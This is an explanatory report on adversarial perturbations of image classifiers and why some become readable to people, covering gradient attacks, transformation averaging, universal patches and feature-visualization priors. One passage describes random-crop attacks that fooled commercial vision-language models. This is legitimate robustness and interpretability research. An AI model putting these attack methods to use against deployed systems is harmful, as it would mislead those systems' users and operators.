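# Why some adversarial perturbations are readable to people: transformation averaging, generative priors and robust classifiers

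## Adversarial perturbations and three senses of "readable"

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, found by optimization, that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. In images, the change is often too faint to notice and usually looks like static when amplified. In some perturbations, though, people can recognize an object, sometimes of the same class that the classifier wrongly reports. Researchers produce such pictures in three main ways: averaging the optimization over random shifts, rotations and noise, restricting it to images that look natural, or attacking a classifier that adversarial training (training on perturbed inputs) has made hard to fool. Researchers still dispute how much the resulting picture reflects the classifier and how much it reflects the optimization method.

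### Scores, gradients and size limits

An image classifier is a function that takes pixel values and returns a score for each class. It converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one and reports the class with the highest probability. A photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, usually enters the classifier as 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Pictures from CIFAR-10, a set with ten classes, are smaller, with 3,072 numbers each.

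The input gradient of a class score gives, for each pixel value, how fast the score rises when that value increases slightly and the others stay fixed. It has one number per pixel value, so it can be displayed as an image. A small step along the gradient raises the score more than a step of the same length in any other direction. Anyone who has the network's weights can compute the gradient with little compute.

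An attack follows the gradient under a size limit, written ε. Some attacks limit the straight-line length of the change (the L2 norm), and others limit the largest change to any single pixel value (the L∞ norm). Under the L∞ limit, the best small step moves every pixel value by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its slope. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) called this the fast gradient sign method and explained why such small changes can have a large effect. If a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m, the step raises it by ε × m × n, so the effect grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel value moves by more than ε. In that paper, a step with ε = 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can record, changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier of the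 time. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a stronger attack, repeats the step many times, recomputing the gradient each time and trimming any change that exceeds the limit.

Deep networks are not weighted sums, and treating them as linear is a rougher approximation than it seems. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks bend more along the sign-step direction than along random ones. This is evidence against the assumption that a network is linear around each image, but weaker evidence against the idea that many tiny changes add up, which does not require exact linearity.

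Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label, the target class; these are the usual terms, as set out by Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) in their survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities*. Most attacks fit their perturbation to a single image, but a universal perturbation has to work on nearly all images. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that one faint pattern can make a classifier err on most natural images. An adversarial patch is plainly visible and covers a small area, like a sticker, and it usually has to work on many images too. Because a patch or universal perturbation cannot rely on the accidental details of one photograph, there is some reason to hope it will carry more general information about the classifier.

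### Why the result usually looks like noise

Far more directions in pixel space change a classifier's score than keep an image looking natural. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated that it takes between 26 and 43 independent quantities to describe the variation among ImageNet images, each of which consists of 150,528 numbers.

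Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, made the corresponding count for the images a classifier accepts. They started from random noise, followed the gradient of one class until its probability passed 0.9, and measured in how many directions the resulting images spread. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the images spread in about 3,060 of the 3,072 available directions, compared with about 10 for natural images of a class. On ImageNet the figure was over 130,000. A different estimator gave lower figures for CIFAR-10, at least 500 for the accepted images and about 20 for natural ones. Part of the spread in the larger figures may come from the starting points, because every search began at noise and stopped as soon as it crossed the threshold. With CLIP, a model that matches images to text, a nonsense string of letters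 gave as broad a set as a real description did. Even so, a search can start from static and reach a confident "cat" while the image still looks like static.

An attack that is not biased towards natural-looking changes will almost never make one. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) illustrates this with a picture of a cat that an attacker wants classified as guacamole. In coordinates where the direction towards the nearest guacamole picture is (1, 0, 0, …, 0), a random perpendicular direction has 0 in the first place and tiny positive or negative values everywhere else. On the screen, it looks like scattered specks, with no hint of green.

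The same can happen without a deep network. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s and calculated the most damaging L∞ perturbation exactly, which is possible for such a model. It raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, and they found nothing in it that a person would readily connect with 3s or 7s.

The choice of size limit also affects how the perturbation looks. A sign step changes a background pixel with a negligible slope by the same ε as a pixel on the object's edge, which spreads static evenly over the image. An L2 step changes each pixel in proportion to its slope, so the perturbation tends to gather around the object's outline. Shamir and colleagues point out that it can take on the general shape of the original object. Such an outline gives some indication of where the classifier is sensitive, but it isn't a picture of the target class.

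### What "readable" can mean

People call a perturbation readable, or interpretable, in three different senses. It is *recognizable* if a person can name what it shows, *target-like* if it shows the target class, and *explanatory* if what a person sees in it lets them predict the classifier's errors on new natural images. A target-like perturbation is always recognizable, but it need not be explanatory. For example, if an attack on a bee photograph adds a fly, the viewer learns only that flies raise the "fly" score, which they would already expect.

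*Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, 2021) includes a patch that is recognizable but not target-like. The researchers wanted a classifier to label bees as flies. When they optimized a patch pixel by pixel, they got a fine-grained pattern without coherent objects. When they instead searched among the outputs of an image generator, the patch showed coloured balls, which nobody would take for a fly.

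The balls may be explanatory, because they suggest that the classifier treats a bee together with bright round objects as a fly. Casper and colleagues recognized that the patch might instead work through a hidden pattern that people overlook, so they pasted an ordinary photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee. The classifier gave "bee" 55% before the change and "fly" 97% after it. No optimized pixels were involved, so a hidden pattern in the patch cannot explain the result. However, one picture is weak evidence for a general rule about bees and round objects.

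### The data manifold and a two-pixel example

The argument about directions is usually stated geometrically. It assumes that images that look like real data lie on or near a thin curved sheet, called the data manifold, inside the space of all possible pixel arrays. Close to any one image the sheet is nearly flat, and the flat surface that touches it there is the tangent space. The tangent space contains the small changes that leave the picture looking like data, such as slightly more contrast or slightly less light.

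Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, write P for the projection onto the tangent space, the operation that keeps the part of a change lying along the sheet and discards the rest. It splits the gradient ∇f of a score f in two:

∇f = P∇f + (I − P)∇f

Here I is the identity, which leaves a perturbation unchanged. P∇f is the on-manifold part of the gradient, and (I − P)∇f is the off-manifold part. The two parts are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the gradient. The off-manifold share of this squared length is 0 when the gradient lies along the data manifold and close to 1 when it is almost perpendicular to the manifold.

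The smallest example has two pixels, x₁ and x₂. In real images x₁ varies and x₂ is always 0, so the data manifold is the horizontal axis, and P keeps x₁ and sets x₂ to 0. Let the classifier's score for some class be x₁ + 5x₂. On real images only x₁ affects the score, and the classifier may be perfectly accurate. But the score's gradient is (1, 5), with an on-manifold part (1, 0) and an off-manifold part (0, 5).

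An attacker who wants to raise the score by 1 and stay among real images has to move a distance of 1 along the axis. Following the gradient gives the same rise with a step of (1/26, 5/26), which has a length of about 0.2 and is at 79 degrees to the axis. The part of this step along the axis contributes only 1/26 of the rise, or about 4%, and the rest comes from a pixel that never varies in the data.

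A classifier may put a weight of 5 on such a pixel because training never changed that weight. If x₂ is 0 in every training image, its weight has no effect on the output during training, so the weight keeps its random initial value. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves a general version of this for small networks. When the training data lie on a flat subspace, a large gradient perpendicular to that subspace remains after training. Starting from smaller random weights or adding a strong enough penalty on large weights reduces the problem.

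Real image manifolds are curved and nobody has a formula for them, so Shamir and colleagues approximated them with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and expands it again. For tangent directions, they used the directions in which the output image changes when the code changes slightly. They then split the perturbations from ordinary PGD attacks into on- and off-manifold parts, and ran separate attacks restricted to one or the other. Their figures for MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are shown here beside those for the toy case.

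| | Two pixels | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the perturbation ÷ length of its on-manifold part | 5.1 | 3.7 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| The same ratio expected for a random direction | 1.4 | 7 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Share of the effect due to the on-manifold part | 4% | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Distance needed on the manifold ÷ distance with no constraint | 5.1 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| Distance needed off the manifold ÷ distance with no constraint | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.02 |

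The toy case comes surprisingly close, except in the second row. A random direction in the plane is not especially likely to leave the axis, so the steepness there has to come from the weight of 5. In real images, a random direction already leaves the manifold about as steeply as the attack does. This suggests that the attack leaves the manifold steeply mainly because so many directions lead off it. It gives little support to Shamir and colleagues' stronger claim that networks develop large perpendicular gradients because these make training easier.

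The on-manifold parts were readable. In an attack that turned an 8 into a 2, this part darkened only the strokes that close the 8's two loops. A viewer would call it target-like, but on-manifold parts contribute an average of 8% of the effect across the MNIST attacks.

Pope and colleagues call the manifold hypothesis controversial and warn that a dataset may not resemble a sample from any manifold. The autoencoder for ImageNet was trained only on goldfish and white sharks and used 3,584 dimensions, about eighty times the 43 that Pope and colleagues estimate for all of ImageNet. With 43 dimensions, the random ratio in the table would be 59 instead of 6.5. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) provides valuable evidence because it uses letters generated from a thousand fonts by known transformations, so the true manifold is known. The nearest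 point on that manifold to an attacked letter was almost always the original letter, as expected if the attack had moved the letter off the manifold at a right angle.

Adversarial examples also exist on the data manifold. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) describes a search for them on artificial data that lie on a sphere, where a point stays on the sphere as long as its length is fixed. Stutz and colleagues found some in real datasets, including an 8 that had lost its tail, though these were much harder to obtain than ordinary adversarial examples. If such a change goes far enough, a 5 becomes a real 6, and a classifier that labels it "6" is correct.

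### Robust and non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) also describes the same errors, in terms of the features that predict the label. It defines a feature as any function from images to numbers, and calls a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label. A robust feature stays correlated with the label even under the worst perturbation within the size limit. A non-robust feature is useful on ordinary images, but small perturbations can destroy or reverse its correlation with the label.

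The two-pixel example shows that non-robust features and off-manifold directions can differ, although Shamir and colleagues associate the two. The second pixel is 0 in every real image, so it predicts nothing and is not a useful feature. The sum x₁ + 5x₂ does predict the label and is easy to flip, so it formally counts as a non-robust feature, although all of its predictive power comes from x₁. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their definition admits such mixtures. They argue that mixtures cannot explain their own experiments, in which new classifiers trained on perturbed images carrying the target label learned to label ordinary images. They also allow that some adversarial examples may have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that do not directly use non-robust features and instead exploit weaknesses of one particular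 set of weights. Examples that exploit a leftover weight of 5 on a pixel that never varies would be bugs of this kind.

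## Averaging the attack over random transformations

A perturbation optimized for one photograph fits that photograph's exact pixel values. If the camera tilts or the light dims, those values change and the classifier often returns to the right answer. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) proposed expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimizes a perturbation for its average effect under many such random changes. Their goal was to fool classifiers with physical objects, not to make perturbations readable. But averaging also changes how a perturbation looks, because it cancels much of the fine-grained noise.

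### The objective and one step of the search

Let x be the original image, x′ the perturbed image, y the target class and t a random transformation, such as a rotation by some angle. EOT searches for the x′ that maximizes

E[log P(y | t(x′))] − λ × E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

where E is the average over random choices of t. The first term is high when the classifier gives the target class a high probability after the transformation. The second is a penalty for visible change. Athalye and colleagues measured the distance d in a colour space where equal distances look about equally different to people, and the number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

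At each step the attacker draws a batch of transformations, applies each one to the current x′ and computes the gradient for every transformed copy. The attacker then maps each gradient back to the original pixel positions. For example, if a transformation rotated the image ten degrees clockwise, the attacker rotates its gradient ten degrees anticlockwise. The attacker averages the realigned gradients, changes x′ a little in the direction of the average, clips any invalid pixel values to the valid range and draws new transformations for the next step.

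For a solid object, the attacker changes the texture on its surface, and the transformation is rendering the object in some pose and light. Each pixel of the rendering is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a background value, so the attacker can use the same weights to compute the gradient for the texture. Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 renderings. New poses take a lot of computation, so they reused up to 32 of the 40 in the next step.

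### A printed turtle and a toaster sticker

Athalye and colleagues attacked Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, using 1,000 photographs, each with a random target class. The transformations rescaled the picture by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, rotated it by up to 22.5 degrees either way, shifted it, changed its brightness slightly and added noise. Under fresh random transformations, the classifier classified the pictures as the target class 96.4% of the time on average. The average was 83.4% for 200 simulated objects, and some objects were far below it.

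They then printed a turtle perturbed to be classified as "rifle" and a baseball perturbed to be classified as "espresso", and took 100 photographs of each. The classifier labeled 82 of the turtle photographs "rifle" and only 2 as a kind of turtle. It labeled 59 of the baseball photographs "espresso" and 10 "baseball". It labeled the unperturbed prints correctly in every photograph.

Athalye and colleagues describe many of their perturbations as imperceptible and others as noticeable, with the original object always identifiable. They mention no rifle on the turtle's shell, and their penalty on visible change would have discouraged one. They did notice that when the classifier missed the target label "rifle" for the turtle, it often output "revolver", "holster" or "assault rifle", and when it missed the target for the baseball, it often output "coffee" or "bakery". The perturbation evidently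 raised the scores of related classes as well as the target. This is weak evidence about what the perturbation looks like, because related scores tend to rise together in a classifier, and a perturbation that looks like static could have the same effect.

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) dropped the requirement that the change be hard to see. They pasted a patch into photographs at random positions, sizes and angles, and maximized the average log-probability of the target class over both photographs and transformations. They trained one "toaster" patch on five ImageNet classifiers together, so they also averaged over models. When they printed the patch and laid it on a table beside a banana, the output of VGG16, one of the five classifiers, changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%.

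*Adversarial Patch* (2017) says only that the patch is far more salient to a network than real objects are, and that people may take it for a form of art. In its control experiment, a photograph of a real toaster, pasted in the same way, fooled the classifiers much less often than the patch did. *Robust Synthesis of Adversarial Visual Examples Using a Deep Image Prior* (2019) likewise reports that optimized patches outperformed a large picture of the target class, for ten random classes. So even if a viewer finds toaster-like parts in such a patch, the resemblance cannot account for all of its effectiveness.

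Brown and colleagues also made patches constrained to resemble a tie-dye pattern with a peace sign, and these kept much of their effectiveness. An attacker can therefore make a patch robust to transformations and still have considerable choice about how it looks.

### An ordinary attack on a smoother classifier

Write f(x) for the log-probability of the target class, and define a second function that averages f over the transformations:

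F(x) = E[f(t(x))]

All the transformations so far have the form t(x) = Ax + b, where the matrix A moves or rescales pixel values and b adds something to them. Since the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients,

∇F(x) = E[Aᵀ∇f(t(x))]

where Aᵀ, the transpose of A, carries each gradient back to the original pixels. The right-hand side is exactly what an EOT step estimates. EOT against f is therefore an ordinary gradient attack on F, the smoothed classifier. Anything readable in the result is in the first place a fact about F, and it holds for f only as far as the two functions agree.

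F averages log-probabilities, so it penalizes failures more heavily than an average of probabilities would. Suppose the target class gets 98% under one transformation and 2% under another. The average probability is 50%, but the average log-probability corresponds to only 14%. A pattern that works well from only one angle therefore scores badly, and the search concentrates on the transformations under which the attack is failing.

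In practice the attacker can only average over a sample of transformations. In a batch of 40, the component shared by all the gradients keeps its full length after averaging, while unrelated components of equal length shrink by a factor of √40, to about 16%. With a single transformation per step, the unrelated components can cancel only over many steps. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports that two heavily overlapping crops of an image can have nearly perpendicular gradients, in which case the gradient from one crop is a poor estimate of the average.

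### Why random shifts blur the gradient

The effect on appearance is easiest to calculate for a linear score, which is a weighted sum of pixel values. Shifting the image three pixels to the right before scoring it gives the same result as shifting the weights three pixels to the left. The smoothed score, averaged over random shifts, is therefore another weighted sum, whose weights are the average of many shifted copies of the original weights. Because the weights of a linear score are its gradient, this averaging is exactly a blur of the gradient, apart from effects at the image border.

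The amount of blurring depends on how fine the pattern is. Take stripes in the weights that repeat every p pixels, cos(2πa/p) at position a. After a shift by δ they become cos(2π(a − δ)/p). If shifts to the left and right are equally likely, the average over δ is the original stripe pattern multiplied by E[cos(2πδ/p)]. For Gaussian shifts with standard deviation σ, this factor is

exp(−2π²σ²/p²)

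With σ = 2 pixels, it comes to:

| Period of the stripes | 4 pixels | 8 pixels | 16 pixels | 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength left after averaging | 0.7% | 29% | 73% | 93% |

If a striped pattern repeats every 4 pixels, a two-pixel shift puts its light stripes where the dark ones were, so the original and shifted copies cancel when averaged. The same shift is small compared with a pattern that repeats every 32 pixels, so those copies still mostly line up. If the two patterns start out equally strong, averaging over random shifts leaves the coarse one about 130 times stronger.

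Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, introduced a shortcut for this averaging in deep networks. They computed one gradient and blurred it with a 15 × 15 grid of averaging weights, instead of computing a gradient for each of 225 shifted images. They wanted to fool classifiers other than the one they had access to. With a single sign step against Inception v3, the blurring raised the success rate against an adversarially trained version of the network from 15.6% to 28.2%. The perturbations became smoother as the grid grew, but Dong and colleagues report no objects in them.

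The shortcut assumes that the gradient at a shifted image equals the gradient at the unshifted one. Dong and colleagues justify this by arguing that convolutional networks recognize an object wherever it appears in the image, and they show that the loss changes little over shifts of up to ten pixels. But a stable loss does not establish the assumption. If shifts had no effect on the score, the gradient would shift with the image. Shifting the gradients back would then make them all identical, so averaging them would not cause any blur.

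Averaging over shifts blurs the part of the gradient that stays at fixed places on the pixel grid while the image moves. The part that moves with the image survives intact, whether it is fine or coarse, and the part that changes erratically from one shift to the next averages out. The table is exact for linear scores, but the gradients of real networks presumably contain all three parts, so it is only a rough guide to what EOT does to a deep network.

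### Rotation, scaling, noise and colour

Rotation and scaling also move pixels, but by amounts that depend on position. A rotation of 22.5 degrees leaves the centre in place and moves a point 100 pixels away from it by about 39 pixels. Averaging over rotations therefore smears a fixed pattern along arcs, leaving only rings around the centre, while averaging over scales smears it along lines running outwards, leaving only spokes. If the picture also shifts at random, the centre moves too, and fine rings and spokes disappear.

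Noise works differently, because it changes pixel values without moving the pixels. It matters only when the score is curved, because on a linear score the noise averages to zero and leaves the gradient unchanged. If the score ripples up and down as the image changes steadily in some direction, the formula for stripes applies again, with distances measured in pixel values. Under noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the strongest that Athalye and colleagues used, a ripple that repeats every 0.2 keeps 0.7% of its strength.

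Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, give the gradient of the noise-averaged loss in a form that contains no gradient of the network:

∇E[ℓ(x + η)] = E[ℓ(x + η) × η] / σ²

Here ℓ is the loss the attacker minimizes and η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. An attacker without the network's weights can estimate the right-hand side by adding random noise patterns to the image, recording the loss for each one, multiplying each pattern by its loss and averaging the results. Randomized smoothing builds the same kind of averaging into the classifier to make it robust. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019) reports that adversarial perturbations computed against such classifiers resemble the target class.

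Like noise, colour changes leave the average gradient of a linear score unchanged, whether they add a constant brightness or multiply each colour channel by a random factor that averages one. For their printed objects, Athalye and colleagues multiplied each channel by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3 because colour printers are inaccurate. When the score is curved, such variation works against patterns that succeed only at one exact shade, but it does not favour any particular shape.

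### Averaging over photographs

A universal perturbation has to work on many photographs, so its gradient is also averaged, but over source images instead of transformations. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) isolated the effect of this averaging by comparing targeted perturbations made for a single image with ones made for a whole set, using PGD under the same L2 limit. The classifier was a standard ResNet-18 trained on ten broad groups of ImageNet classes, and the search used no image prior or random transformations.

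The single-image perturbations were incomprehensible even when magnified. In the universal ones, Park and colleagues saw dog and cat heads, birds, outlines of cars and trucks, an insect and mushrooms, each in the perturbation for the matching class. In this report's terms, these universal perturbations are recognizable and target-like. However, the researchers knew the target class when they looked, and people often see a shape they expect in an ambiguous pattern.

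They also cut 64 random squares out of a perturbation, scaled them to the same L2 norm and tested each one alone. The target class was easiest to see in the most effective squares. This suggests that the classifier responded mainly to the parts that people could read.

The universal perturbations also tolerated shifts to some extent, without being optimized for it. Single-image perturbations did no better than the chance rate of 10% when shifted by more than eight pixels. The tolerance is probably limited, because Athalye and colleagues had found in preliminary experiments that universal perturbations are not inherently robust to transformations. It plausibly arises because a large set of photographs contains similar things at many different positions, so averaging over the set has some of the same effect as averaging over shifts.

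Averaging over photographs also removed information. Park and colleagues repeated an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues in which a new classifier learns only from perturbed images that carry the target label. Training on single-image perturbations gave 74.5% accuracy on ordinary images, and training on universal ones gave at most 23.2%. Accuracy was 57% when each perturbation had to work on two images, 34% with 16 and 19% with 256. Part of the drop may come from repetition, because a network can memorize a small set of patterns without learning anything general. Still, the perturbations that people could read carried less of what helps a classifier on ordinary images, so studying only those would miss most of the non-robust features that the classifier uses.

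### Random crops in recent attacks

Transformation averaging is now common in attacks on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that the perturbations in failed attacks were spread almost uniformly and lacked clear detail. Each step of their attack crops a random region covering between half and all of the image, enlarges it to full size, and changes the pixels so that three versions of CLIP represent the region more like a picture of the target. These perturbations succeeded more than 90% of the time against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, which the attackers could not access while optimizing. The refined version in *Pushing the Frontier*, which searches for gradients that agree across crops, succeeded 60–61% of the time against the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

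Li and colleagues attribute the success to semantic detail that the crops add in the central part of the image. *VEAttack* (2025), which presents a rival attack, gives some support to the claim that this detail is visible. It notes that Li and colleagues' perturbations tend to contain semantic information and points to word-shaped marks in a sky. A viewer can recognize the marks as writing, but the description does not connect them with the target.

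The crops alone probably do not produce this content. The objective also contains a picture of the target, which the search can partly copy, and it averages over three models. The content is concentrated in the centre because a random crop of at least half the image includes the central pixels much more often than those at the edge. Showing that cropping makes the content readable would require running the same attack with and without it and asking people who do not know the target what they see.

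### Whether smoothness is enough

Attacks restricted to coarse patterns can test whether removing fine detail is enough to make a perturbation readable. Guo and colleagues ran such attacks. They wrote the perturbation as a sum of waves, as JPEG compression does with images, and allowed only the longest waves. When the shortest allowed wave was about 16 pixels, the attacker controlled 2,352 numbers instead of 150,528. The attack still succeeded on every image, with a perturbation about 1.6 times as long as the unrestricted one. When the shortest was about 32 pixels, it succeeded on 95.5% of images.

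When Guo and colleagues displayed these perturbations alone, they saw increasingly smooth patterns, and in other attacks patches of colour, but reported no objects. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) used a larger size limit, 16 of the 255 brightness levels. At that limit the coarse perturbations were plainly visible but did not change what the picture seemed to show, so a standing woman was still recognisable as one. Blurring the perturbation with a Gaussian filter, which random shifts approximate, had much the same effect on success rates as removing the short waves.

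Many of these attacks were untargeted and had no particular class to depict, which weakens the test. Neither group asked independent viewers what they saw. But Casper and colleagues' pixel-by-pixel bee patch had a target and was optimized under random transformations, and it also lacked coherent objects.

A smooth pattern can also look natural without depicting anything. *Guessing Smart* (2018) creates coarse perturbations with Perlin noise, a texture generator from computer graphics, and describes the patterns as looking reasonably natural. The generator produces them without using a classifier.

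Smoothness achieves so little because it leaves an attacker too many dimensions. Natural images vary in only a few dozen independent ways, while the coarse patterns of Guo and colleagues can vary in 2,352, so nearly all smooth images are unlike any photograph. Staying smooth also made the perturbation only about 1.6 times as long, compared with 5.7 times for staying on the data manifold in the ImageNet attacks of Shamir and colleagues. The gap is wide, although the comparison is loose because the classifiers and methods differ.

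Averaging discards patterns that change under the chosen transformations and keeps the others, whether or not real images contain them. In the two-pixel example, averaging over noise leaves the gradient at (1, 5), although the second pixel is always 0 in real images. Averaging over random swaps of the two pixels, the smallest possible shift, changes the gradient to (3, 3). This reduces its angle to the data manifold from 79 to 45 degrees, but half of its squared length still lies in a direction in which real images never vary. Averaging can uncover a bird or a dog's head when the classifier's gradients share one across many photographs, as in the universal perturbations of Park and colleagues. If the gradients share only a smooth blotch, the average will be a smooth blotch, because no term in the EOT objective favours images that depict something.

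## Image priors that need no trained generator

A prior is any constraint or preference that makes a search favour some images over others before the classifier scores them. Researchers developed many hand-built priors for feature visualization, which synthesizes an image that strongly activates a chosen unit or class of a network. The search follows the gradient, as an adversarial attack does, but it usually starts from random noise instead of a photograph and has no limit on how much it can change the image.

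### Penalties and jitter

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) compared the main techniques on GoogLeNet. Without any constraint, the image filled with noise and fine repetitive patterns that the unit responded to strongly. If the search ran long enough, some of what the unit detects in real images also appeared, but the fine patterns dominated.

They trace part of the problem to the network's architecture. Many networks move a filter across the image two or more pixels at a time, so the filter covers some pixels more often than others. If the filter is three pixels wide and moves by two, it covers the pixels along a row alternately once and twice. This uneven coverage gives the gradient a checkerboard pattern, whatever the image shows.

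One remedy is to penalize total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels. The search then maximizes

score(x) − λ × Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|

where the sum runs over all pairs of neighbouring pixels i and j, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A row of eight pixels alternating between 0 and 1 has a total variation of 7, while four 0s followed by four 1s have a total variation of 1. Stripes therefore cost the most, but every real edge costs something too. Olah and colleagues make the same objection to blurring the image after each step. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image but preserves its edges, does slightly better.

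Jitter is EOT with mild transformations: the image is shifted at random before each step, often with small rotations and changes of scale. For most of their pictures, Olah and colleagues used shifts of up to 16 pixels followed by shifts of up to 8, rotations of up to 5 degrees and rescaling by up to 5%. They found that even small transformations suppressed much of the noise, especially when combined with a penalty on fine detail. This may be partly because random shifts average out patterns fixed to the pixel grid, such as the checkerboard.

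Olah and colleagues order all these methods by how strongly they regularize the search. With no regularization, the search produces adversarial examples, and with the strongest it amounts to looking through real photographs. Stronger priors give more realistic pictures but can introduce misleading correlations. They warn that with a learned prior, such as an image generator, it may be unclear what came from the network and what came from the prior.

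Hand-built priors raise a similar doubt. An article from the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems points out that researchers adjust the method as well as the image, and keep a new penalty or setting if it makes the pictures easier to understand. Readable pictures obtained this way can't confirm that the network's features are readable. The patterns that the priors remove may also matter to the network. Olah and colleagues describe these patterns as a kind of cheating that doesn't occur in real life, but experiments by Ilyas and colleagues suggest that noise-like patterns can help to classify ordinary images.

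### How a change of coordinates changes the picture

Olah and colleagues got their best pictures by also changing the variables that the search adjusts. Instead of pixel values, they used the strengths of waves that add up to the image, scaled so that coarse and fine waves have equal energy in typical photographs. They also replaced red, green and blue with colour axes that are uncorrelated in the training images. These coordinates can represent any image, and each image's score stays the same, but the search gives a different result, as an example with four pixels in a row can show.

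Suppose the gradient of the score is (4, −2, 4, −2). This is the sum of a constant part, (1, 1, 1, 1), and an alternating part, (3, −3, 3, −3). A gradient step of size 1 in pixel coordinates adds this gradient to the image, so the stripes are three times as strong as the overall brightening.

Now add one coarse variable c that all four pixels share, so that pixel i has the value pᵢ + c. The score rises by 4 − 2 + 4 − 2 = 4 per unit of c. A step of size 1 therefore changes the pᵢ by (4, −2, 4, −2) as before and raises c by 4. Together, these add

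(8, 2, 8, 2) = (5, 5, 5, 5) + (3, −3, 3, −3)

The constant part has grown from 1 to 5, and the alternating part is still 3. All four pixels get brighter, with stripes that are weaker than the overall brightening. Every image remains reachable, because the four pᵢ can produce any image without c.

The sign steps used under an L∞ limit make this difference larger. In pixel coordinates, a sign step adds (1, −1, 1, −1), which has no constant part. With the shared variable, it adds (2, 0, 2, 0), whose constant and alternating parts are equally strong. Olah and colleagues likewise observed that measuring steps by the L∞ norm increases fine detail, while their new coordinates reduce it.

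In general, if the image is x = Wz, where z holds the new variables and W is a fixed matrix, a gradient step of size η in z changes the image by

Δx = η W Wᵀ ∇f(x)

The matrix W Wᵀ rescales the gradient, strengthening some patterns relative to others. In the four-pixel case, it multiplies the constant part by 5 and the alternating part by 1. If W scales each wave in inverse proportion to its frequency, a wave that repeats every 4 pixels grows 64 times more slowly than one that repeats every 32, given equal gradients. Blurring the gradient, as Dong and colleagues did to imitate random shifts, is another such change of coordinates.

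*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (Mordvintsev et al., 2018) explains why changing the coordinates used to describe an image can change which peak a search reaches when the score has several. If the score had only one peak, a patient search would reach it in either set of coordinates. In the paper's toy example, two numbers, x and y, are each adjusted to minimize (z² − 1)², which is lowest at z = 1 and z = −1. If x starts at 0.5 and y at −0.1, separate searches with small steps take x to 1 and y to −1. When a shared variable is added to both numbers, the stronger pull on x also raises y. Small steps from the same starting point then carry y past zero, and both numbers end at 1.

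Olah and colleagues could not tell whether their coordinates only speed up the search or also change which peak it reaches. The search kept improving as they exponentially increased the number of steps, so it had not reached a peak. However, the coordinates reduced fine patterns even with all other constraints off. The pictures also seemed much better and developed faster, and adding jitter improved them further. They caution that fair comparisons are difficult because each method needs its own settings.

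Some parameterizations cannot represent every image. Mordvintsev and colleagues also represented the image with a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, and they optimized the network's weights. The pictures looked like paintings made with moving beams of light. The visualization objective was a standard one, so this look must come largely from the small network.

### Fixing the spectrum by hand

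The coordinates that worked on GoogLeNet work less well on newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used them to make ten pictures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. On average, fine waves were much stronger in these pictures than in photographs. Favoring coarse patterns only slows the growth of fine ones, which still build up if the gradient keeps adding to them.

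Fel and colleagues therefore replaced the preference with a strict constraint. Each wave has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (where its crests fall). They fixed each magnitude at its average over ImageNet photographs and searched only over the phases. They then needed only random crops and added noise as transformations, whereas Olah and colleagues had used a longer series of shifts, rotations and rescalings.

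A natural magnitude spectrum with random phases gives only a cloudy texture, so a recognizable shark must come from the phases that the search selected. The network's gradient guides that selection, which is some reason to attribute the shark to the network. But the prior still contains information from photographs, and it excludes any pattern that depends on unusual magnitudes.

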